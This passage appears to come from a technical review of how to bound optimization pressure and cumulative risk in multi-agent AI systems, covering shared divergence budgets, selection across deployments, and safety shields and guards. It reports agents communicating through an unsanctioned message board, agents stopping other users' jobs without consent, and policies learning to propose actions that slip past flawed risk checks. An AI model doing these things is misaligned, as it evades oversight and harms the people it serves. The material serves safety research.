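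The models seemed to treat the identifier as a random draw and participate if it fell in the lowest third of its range. Unanimity fell to 61% for Sol and 69% for Gemini when the agents were instructed to choose independently and at random. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better, and all three models tested with such numbers followed them in all 768 answers. However, the effect of a shared identifier depended on details of the prompt, and it weakened when the identifier was labeled as belonging to a record instead of the agent.

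The same team found a similar effect in a task with limited resources. In Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, nine agents each sent a job to one of two servers, one able to handle six jobs and the other two. The prompts included random numbers without saying how to use them. Both conditions used the same set of numbers, but in one, all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other, each saw a different one. GPT-6.1 Sol sent almost the same share of jobs to the larger server in both conditions (160 and 158 out of 216), but its groups completed an average of 7.25 jobs with different numbers and 5.12 with shared ones. Two other models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, sent nearly every job to the larger server in both conditions.

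Developers also cannot assume that agents are isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) describes supposedly isolated agents that communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

### When agents work as a team

Agents that cooperate openly can also produce results that tests of a single agent would not predict. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared one agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, one acting as project manager and eight as programmers. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between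 catching cases and limiting cost.

The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. The drop was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview dropped 3 points and the other four models dropped 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore did not reliably predict its result on the other.

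On the sepsis task, much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility, where each agent leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. After a statistical adjustment for these three behaviours, the average advantage of a single agent over a team fell from 24 points to 4. The adjustment cannot prove that these behaviours caused the gap, and the link was weaker for the news task.

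Having the agents review each other's work and share a group chat did not reliably help. The most effective remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. This returned performance to the single-agent level on the sepsis task and came close on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. All the models were versions of Claude, so other developers' models may respond differently.

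A cap on each programming agent's divergence would probably not have caught the problem, because each agent can stay within its assignment and write an ordinary, competent module even when the assembled program sends patients home untreated.

### Selection between deployments

Optimization pressure can also build up after the agents have finished. Suppose 1,000 deployments each choose from the better half of ordinary options, and a company publishes only the highest-scoring result. Each deployment can at most double an option's probability, but picking the best of 1,000 can multiply it by up to another 1,000. The published result can be up to 2,000 times as likely as under the base distribution, which is 11 bits, and only one of those bits appears in the deployments' own records. The company's choice alone can add a KL divergence of up to 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, relative to what the deployments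 produce, according to the bound of Beirami and colleagues.

If the company then trains a new model on the outputs it keeps, the pressure carries over to the next round. Keeping the best tenth of outputs in each of five rounds can make an output 100,000 times as likely as it was at the start. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that when a model is repeatedly retrained on outputs that people prefer, the average reward rises and its variance vanishes, so the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest rewards. If those rewards come from a flawed proxy, the model converges on whatever the proxy rates highest.

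Mixing in data from the base distribution can stop this growth. Suppose users pick the better of two outputs, these picks make up a quarter of the next training set, and the rest comes from the base distribution. If no output is more than R times as likely as under the base distribution, and the new model reproduces its training data exactly, the next limit is

0.75 + 0.25 × 2R

If R starts at 1, this stays at or below 1.5 no matter how many rounds follow. If the picks make up at least half of the data, the limit keeps growing.

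Users can also select. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates 512 people with AI assistants, and the less successful users imitate the more successful ones. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied agents that shared a public wiki in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* and found that copying can shape a group even without scores.

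In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) calculate which behaviour prevails when successful copies multiply and unsuccessful ones disappear. In their example, the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and every copy faces the same condition at the same time. If all copies always pursue the task, the population dies out the first time the environment rewards obeying the rule. The population grows fastest when 80% of copies pursue the task and 20% obey the rule, although each copy then succeeds only 68% of the time.

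Any other mixture grows more slowly, and its loss per generation equals the KL divergence of the environment's reward frequencies from the mixture. A population split 95–5 loses 0.14 nats per generation, so after 40 generations it is typically about 270 times smaller than the 80–20 population. The model is highly simplified, since real developers rarely delete every copy that fails once. But it shows that selection pulls a population towards what the environment rewards, whatever the base distribution. In a test environment that rewards only finished tasks, the copies that always pursue the task take over.

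To account for the pressure from selection between deployments, a developer would have to record how many candidates each kept output was chosen from, including candidates deleted long ago.

### Dividing a shared total

If several agents share one limit on divergence, someone has to decide how much each may use. The main methods differ in how long agents wait and how much of the budget goes unused:

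| Method | Delay | Unused budget | Who controls spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | None | Whatever some agents don't need | Each agent, up to its share |
| Central ledger | One check before every choice | Little | The ledger |
| Local shares with transfers | Only when a share runs out | Some, until agents can transfer it | Each agent, with a coordinator for transfers |
| Sequential quota | None | Little, if the agent plans well | The agent, from a fixed list |
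| Limit on joint outcomes | Until the others' actions are visible | Does not apply | A gateway that can block actions |

Equal shares are simple but can waste budget. If 100 agents share ten bits equally and only ten of them face a choice where selection helps, nine bits go unused. In *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation*, Shek, Shi and Tokekar (2025) trained several agents together under a single total KL limit instead of the same limit for each agent, and gave more of the total to agents that would improve most per unit of divergence. This raised final performance by more than 22.5% with the same total. These limits apply to each training update, so the result concerns how to divide a budget, not how far the agents end up from their original behaviour. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) uses the same idea for risk, splitting a plan's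 total allowed chance of failure among its constraints in the way that minimizes the plan's cost function.

A central ledger wastes less of the budget, but agents that arrive early can use it all up. *Privacy Budget Scheduling* (2021) addresses this for programs that analyse private data. Each of the first N programs to arrive unlocks 1/N of the budget, and the scheduler divides the unlocked budget among the programs waiting. The ledger must also be able to refuse requests, like a privacy filter and unlike an odometer, which only tracks the privacy loss so far.

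If each deployment or agent has its own share of the budget, it can spend that share without checking the shared total before every choice. Databases with copies in several places use this method, called escrow, to keep a shared number from falling below zero. Each copy receives a number of allowed subtractions and can use them without contacting the others (*Conflict-free Replicated Data Types*, 2018). Balegas, Serra and colleagues found that this had much lower delays than keeping all copies strictly in agreement (*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants*, 2015).

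Zhu and Wang prove that agents that lose contact with each other can keep spending safely only from shares assigned in advance. If one unit of the budget remains unassigned, neither of two disconnected agents can tell whether the other has spent it. Letting both spend it risks exceeding the budget, and letting neither spend it leaves it unused.

None of these methods makes a small budget enough for a large fleet. Ten bits shared by a million deployments allow each one 0.00001 bits, which is practically the same as imitation. Limiting joint outcomes is more realistic for a fleet. In the coin example, a gateway could block any further heads once 34 of the 41 agents had chosen heads. Independent agents would trigger a block about twice in a million runs, and the coordinated group would trigger one in half of its runs. But the designers must know which combinations are dangerous, and the gateway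 must see every action before it takes effect.

### Quotas and budgets in economics

Economists have studied a related problem, in which an employer delegates many decisions to someone who knows more about each case but may be biased. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2011) looks for the rules that work best under the worst possible bias. For example, a school may not know whether a teacher grades too harshly or too generously. Under a strict grading curve, the top 10% of students get an A and the next 15% an A−. The teacher decides only the ranking, and even a biased teacher ranks honestly if they prefer to give better students higher grades. Frankel calls this aligned delegation because every type of teacher behaves as if they shared the school's goals.

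If cases arrive one at a time, the employer can use a sequential quota, a fixed list of actions from which the agent crosses off one for each case. Frankel proves that this is the best rule under a stronger assumption about preferences. A budget is looser and fixes only the total or average, such as a bonus pool of $150,000 or a class average of 3.0. It works best when the agent's bias is constant, as when a teacher wants every grade to be half a point higher. It works poorly when a teacher wants to give everyone a B, or favours many As and many Ds, but fixing the spread of grades as well as the average helps.

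An operator could limit how often a system selects among its options. For example, a system making 1,000 decisions might get ten permits, each letting it choose from the best eighth of its options for one decision. It would have to follow the base distribution for the rest. Each permit allows at most 3 bits of selection, so the total could not exceed 30 bits, and the system could save its permits for the decisions where they helped most. Dividing the 30 bits equally would allow only 0.03 bits per decision, too little to make much difference to any of them.

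Frankel's results depend on the agent and employer agreeing about which cases deserve more. An AI system with a flawed proxy might use all ten permits on the cases where the proxy is most mistaken. The results also assume that payoffs add up across decisions, so they do not cover harms that arise from a combination of decisions. The 30-bit limit still holds in both cases, but Frankel's results no longer support the argument that the system will use those bits well.

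### When nobody divides the budget

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when agents share a resource without rules for dividing it. In one of their four environments, 4 to 16 researchers each had jobs to run overnight, and the shared token budget was too small to run them all. A single coordinator that served every researcher achieved 64% of the best possible value with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. When each researcher had a separate agent and the agents could exchange messages, the figures were 30% and 12%. When the separate agents could not exchange messages, the figures were 7% and 2%.

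In teams of 4 with messaging, 66% of the Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of the GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once. In teams of 16, only 10% and 25% did. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other researchers' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Adding a team lead improved the Claude teams' results at every size, even when the lead could only give advice.

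The coordinator also did better overall in the other environments, which involved merging code, scheduling clinic patients and arranging group orders or bookings. In the clinic, however, stricter booking instructions raised the success rate of the team of separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

The group orders showed why a message may not be enough to enforce a limit. One user in each group had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of completed team runs, someone sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but in only 47% to 67% did that agent have the request in view when it ordered. In reruns of failed Opus 5 cases, agents honoured the request 47% of the time when only a lead could place the order, about the same as when they simply tried again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised this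 to 73%.

A shared divergence budget would need a similar check each time an agent makes a choice. It would be harder to run than a token budget, because a program can count tokens as agents use them, but the divergence of one agent's choice may depend on what the others have done.

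## Risk limits that do hold for a whole run

Developers can also limit the chance of failure directly, instead of limiting divergence from a base distribution. Limiting only the risk at each step is still too weak. If a system has an independent 0.1% chance of failing at each of 1,000 steps, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The remedy is the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events depend on each other. If the risk at step t is at most ε_t, the risk of the whole run is therefore at most

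ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

### Dividing a total risk between steps

The simplest rule gives each of T steps an equal share of the total risk limit ε, or ε/T. A total of 1% over 1,000 steps leaves 0.001% for each step, a hundredth of the risk in the example above. If the steps fail independently and each uses its full share, the true total is 0.995%, so the union bound is nearly exact. The bound is much too high when failures cluster. If all 1,000 steps fail in the same runs, the true total is only 0.001%, and the developer could have allowed 1,000 times as much risk per step.

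For a run with no fixed end, the shares have to shrink fast enough for their sum to stay finite. For example, giving step t a share of 6ε/(π²t²) makes the shares add up to exactly ε. With a total of 1%, the first step gets 0.6%, while step 1,000 gets 6 in a billion, about 1,600 times less than an equal share of a 1,000-step run. A system that runs for years would eventually be allowed almost no risk at each step. Resetting the limit each month would help, but the limit for the whole run would then grow with every month.

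### A shield with a backup policy

Some actions do no harm at once but make later harm hard to avoid, so a useful check has to look ahead. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, do this with two policies. A task policy learns to earn reward, and a backup policy learns to minimize the chance of ever breaking a safety rule. Each step works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The program calculates the chance of ever breaking the rule if the system takes this action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the run.
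3. If that chance is below ε_t, the system takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses.

By their Theorem 1, the total risk is at most ε if the shares add up to at most ε and the backup policy's own risk from the starting state is below ε. This holds for any task policy, even one that tries to break the rule, as long as the calculation in step 2 is correct.

The published proof includes the backup policy's starting risk only for runs where the task policy never acts, but both policies can add risk in the same run. Suppose the backup policy has a 0.9% chance of failure on the first step, and every later step is safe unless the task policy acts. The task policy can then use nearly all of its 1% over the remaining steps, for a total of about 1.9%. The strict bound is the starting risk plus the sum of the shares, so a developer should reserve part of the total allowed risk for the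 backup policy.

The safety rule can cover combinations of actions. The program adds a small memory to the state to track how close the run is to breaking the rule. In a submarine game, one rule required the agent to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and tracking this took about 30 extra states. As with any summary of a run's history, the designer has to know in advance what to track. The method also assumes that a fixed lookahead is long enough to reveal every unsafe action.

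In the main experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on small simulated tasks, ten times each. One task was a simplified Pacman game, with a target of avoiding the ghost in at least 99% of games:

| Basis of the risk estimates | Games without a violation | Average reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities of the game | 99.7% | 0.995 |
| Probabilities estimated from experience | 98.4% | 0.06 |
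| Risk estimated directly, without a model | 89.4% | 0.91 |
| No shield | 39.6% | 0.99 |

With the true probabilities, the shield barely reduced the agent's reward. With estimated probabilities, the agent either missed the target by almost ten points or lost nearly all of its reward. On the other tasks, most of which were smaller, both versions that used estimates met the target or came within about two points of it.

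The team also tested a version with a learned world model on tasks with camera images. In one robot-navigation task, the shield cut the violation rate by about 90% and the reward by 22%. But the risk limit was 1% at each step of a 1,000-step episode. These limits add up to 1,000%, so Theorem 1 guarantees nothing about the result.

### Carrying the remaining budget

Equal shares reserve risk for steps that turn out not to need it. A system can instead keep track of what remains. Goodall and Belardinelli point out that subtracting the full risk of every approved action would count the same future danger again at each step. They subtract only the chance p of failing immediately, then adjust for the fact that the run survived. If a budget ε has to cover both the immediate risk and everything afterwards, the next budget is

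(ε − p)/(1 − p)

Chance events complicate this kind of bookkeeping. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, study limits on expected total cost and treat the remaining budget as part of the state. The system may take an action only if the lowest expected cost that can follow it fits within the budget. Suppose the budget is 5 and a free action leads with equal probability to a state where the lowest expected further cost is 0 or to one where it is 10. The average is 5, so the check allows the action. But if the system carries a budget of 5 into both states, it can spend 5 in the first and must spend 10 in the second, for an average of 7.5, which exceeds the original limit.

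Brahmanage and Kumar's solution sets the next budget to the lowest expected cost from the new state, plus any surplus the last action left. In the example, the lucky state gets a budget of 0 and the unlucky one gets 10, so the average stays at 5. They prove that this rule keeps the expected cost within the original limit. Individual runs can still exceed that limit, and half of the runs in the example incur twice the allowed cost.

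Their experiments show the same pattern. The method learned from recorded data on 38 benchmark tasks, and its average cost was below the limit in all three groups. On one of them, the cost averaged 0.79 of the limit with a spread of 2.10, so some results must have been far above the limit.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, uses a different rule that limits every run. The rule caps each action at the remaining budget divided by the number of remaining steps, and blocks any action that would use more. With a budget of 40 for 40 steps, the first action may use up to 1. If the first 20 actions use nothing, the next may use up to 2. The total can never exceed 40, because no action uses more than its share of what is left. As long as every action obeys the cap, this basic cap never falls. The method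 also multiplies it by a factor that lowers it when traffic is heavy or changing.

In four driving simulators, this shield reduced a trained policy's average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The guarantee covers a cost based on distance to other vehicles, so it does not rule out collisions. It also assumes that some action within the cap is always available, which may not be true when other cars are close on every side.

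### Expected cost, probability of failure, and every run

These methods give three different kinds of guarantee. Suppose a trading program loses $40 million in 2% of its runs and nothing in the rest. The firm could set its $1 million limit in any of three ways:

| Type of limit | The firm's rule | Does the program comply? | Method with this type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | The average loss is at most $1 million | Yes, it is $800,000 | Brahmanage and Kumar |
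| Probability of failure | The chance of losing more than $1 million is at most 1% | No, it is 2% | Goodall and Belardinelli |
| Every run | No run loses more than $1 million | No | Tomashevskiy |

An expected-cost limit gives some protection against large losses. For example, if the average loss is at most $1 million, a $40 million loss can occur in at most 2.5% of runs. If the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the probability of failure. A limit on every run is the strictest, but it requires a cost that the system can keep within bounds whatever happens. Money sent through a gateway meets this requirement, but losses from a falling market do not.

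A limit on the average rate of harmful actions is even weaker over a long run. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phone apps, sets a threshold to keep the expected rate of harmful actions at or below a chosen level, such as 1%. At 1%, tasks of 100 actions could still average one harmful action each.

Some systems share a risk budget across a run without proving any of these guarantees. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) sample several possible outcomes of a language-model agent's next step and score their risk with fixed rules and a language model. They average the scores of the worst outcomes, giving more weight to higher scores, and compare the result with the remaining budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the agent tries another, and after several failures it stops with a safe reply. On one benchmark, the method reduced the success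 rate of direct prompt-injection attacks from 77% to 45% on average. When the budget check was removed from the method, the rate was 86%. The check therefore contributes to the reduction, but like other risk budgets for agents, this one limits only estimated scores.

### Bounding the harm of each action

Goodall and Belardinelli's shield needs accurate probabilities, which real-world systems rarely have. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) ask how a guard could bound harm while it is still uncertain which theory of the world is true. Their guard assigns a prior weight to each theory in a set and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

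Let w be the prior weight of the true theory. If the evidence comes from that theory, the chance that its weight ever drops below δw is at most δ. This follows from Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a positive quantity ever becomes large if it never rises on average. The inverse of the true theory's weight is such a quantity, and it starts at 1/w.

The guard can therefore ignore every theory whose weight is below δw and use the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives. With probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is not too low for any action at any time. The pessimistic imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda uses a similar safeguard.

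The result bounds the harm of one action, and the union bound extends it to many. If the guard approves an action only when its figure is at most c, the total risk over T approved actions is at most

δ + Tc

δ appears only once because it covers the chance that the guard stops considering the true theory at any point in the run. To keep the total at 1% over 1,000 actions, a developer could set δ to 0.5% and c to 5 in a million. If the true theory started with a weight of 0.1%, the guard would have to consider every theory with a weight of at least 5 in a million. Any one of these theories could block an action by giving it a probability of harm above 5 in a million.

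As with the pessimistic imitator, the true theory has to be in the set, and developers must not overestimate its starting weight. The definition of harm also has to include delayed harm. If it covers only the next moment, the guard could approve an action that makes a disaster unavoidable ten steps later.

### Selecting for underestimated risk

The main objection to all of these budgets is that the risk estimates usually come from the same imperfect model that the system uses to plan. Suppose every useful action has a true risk of 1%, the limit is 0.001% per step, and the model misses the danger in one action out of 1,000. The check correctly blocks the other 999. But if the system keeps proposing actions until one passes, it always takes an action whose danger the model missed, which is the optimizer's curse applied to risk. After 1,000 steps, failure is nearly certain, although the recorded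 risks add up to at most 1%.

The damage depends heavily on what happens after a rejection. If the system proposes one action at random per step and a safe backup policy takes over whenever the check blocks that action, the model's mistake affects about one step in 1,000 and adds only about 1% to the risk of the run. Limiting retries is therefore an easy protection, though training can undo it. Goodall and Belardinelli give blocked actions a value of zero during training, which teaches the task policy to propose actions that pass. If the check is wrong about some actions, the policy may learn to propose those more often.

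Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, identifies a related problem with calibrating a guard on recorded behaviour. Once the guard starts blocking actions, the agent may propose different ones, so scores and recordings from an agent without a guard may not show how the agent and guard behave together. The guarantee of *CORA* assumes exchangeability, meaning that new actions and calibration examples are statistically interchangeable. An agent that changes its proposals after a rejection can break that assumption.

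Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Such patterns should be rare at the start of training, and the proposed training doesn't directly favour them because it never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. This argument concerns how the predictor's errors arise. A separate agent that searches for actions the predictor approves could still find its honest mistakes, a case the paper leaves out of scope.

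### What safer estimates cost

One response is to use pessimistic risk estimates. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves that if a gate subtracts an upper bound on each action's risk from the agent's risk budget, and these bounds hold with probability 1 − δ, the agent stays within its budget with at least that probability. But if the upper bounds are ten times the true risks, the budget allows only a tenth as many actions as it would with exact estimates. Tight bounds on small risks also need a lot of data. Establishing a bound of 0.001% at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

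The bounds must also hold for every action the system might select, since a bound that is right only on average leaves errors the system can exploit. Goodall and Belardinelli prove a result of this kind for the version of their shield that estimates probabilities from experience. It requires accurate estimates for every action in every state, so the system cannot select an action whose estimate is far off. For a grid of 225 squares, with 250 steps, a total risk of 1% and a nine-step lookahead, their formula requires trillions of visits to each combination of square and action.

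An independent check can take fewer resources. If two models each miss the danger in one action out of 1,000, and their errors are unrelated, both miss it in one out of a million. Shared errors, like those that limit ensembles of reward models, reduce the improvement. False alarms also accumulate. If each model wrongly blocks 5% of safe actions, two independent models together block almost 10%.

Bounds that are valid at all times help with long runs, because when each check has its own chance of error, those chances add up. Goodall and Belardinelli allowed a 0.01% chance of error per check in the version of their shield that estimates probabilities. Over the 400 steps of one task, that adds up to 4%, more than the 1% risk the shield was supposed to guarantee. The guard of Bengio and colleagues counts such errors only once, through δ, but it has to consider many theories that are almost certainly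 false.

All three replies make the guard block more actions, and a guarantee that covers only risk does not limit how many it blocks. Ray notes that a guard may be able to meet a calibrated safety target only by blocking everything. The Pacman agent that estimated the game's probabilities came close to this, since it avoided the ghost in 98.4% of games but hardly ever collected the food.
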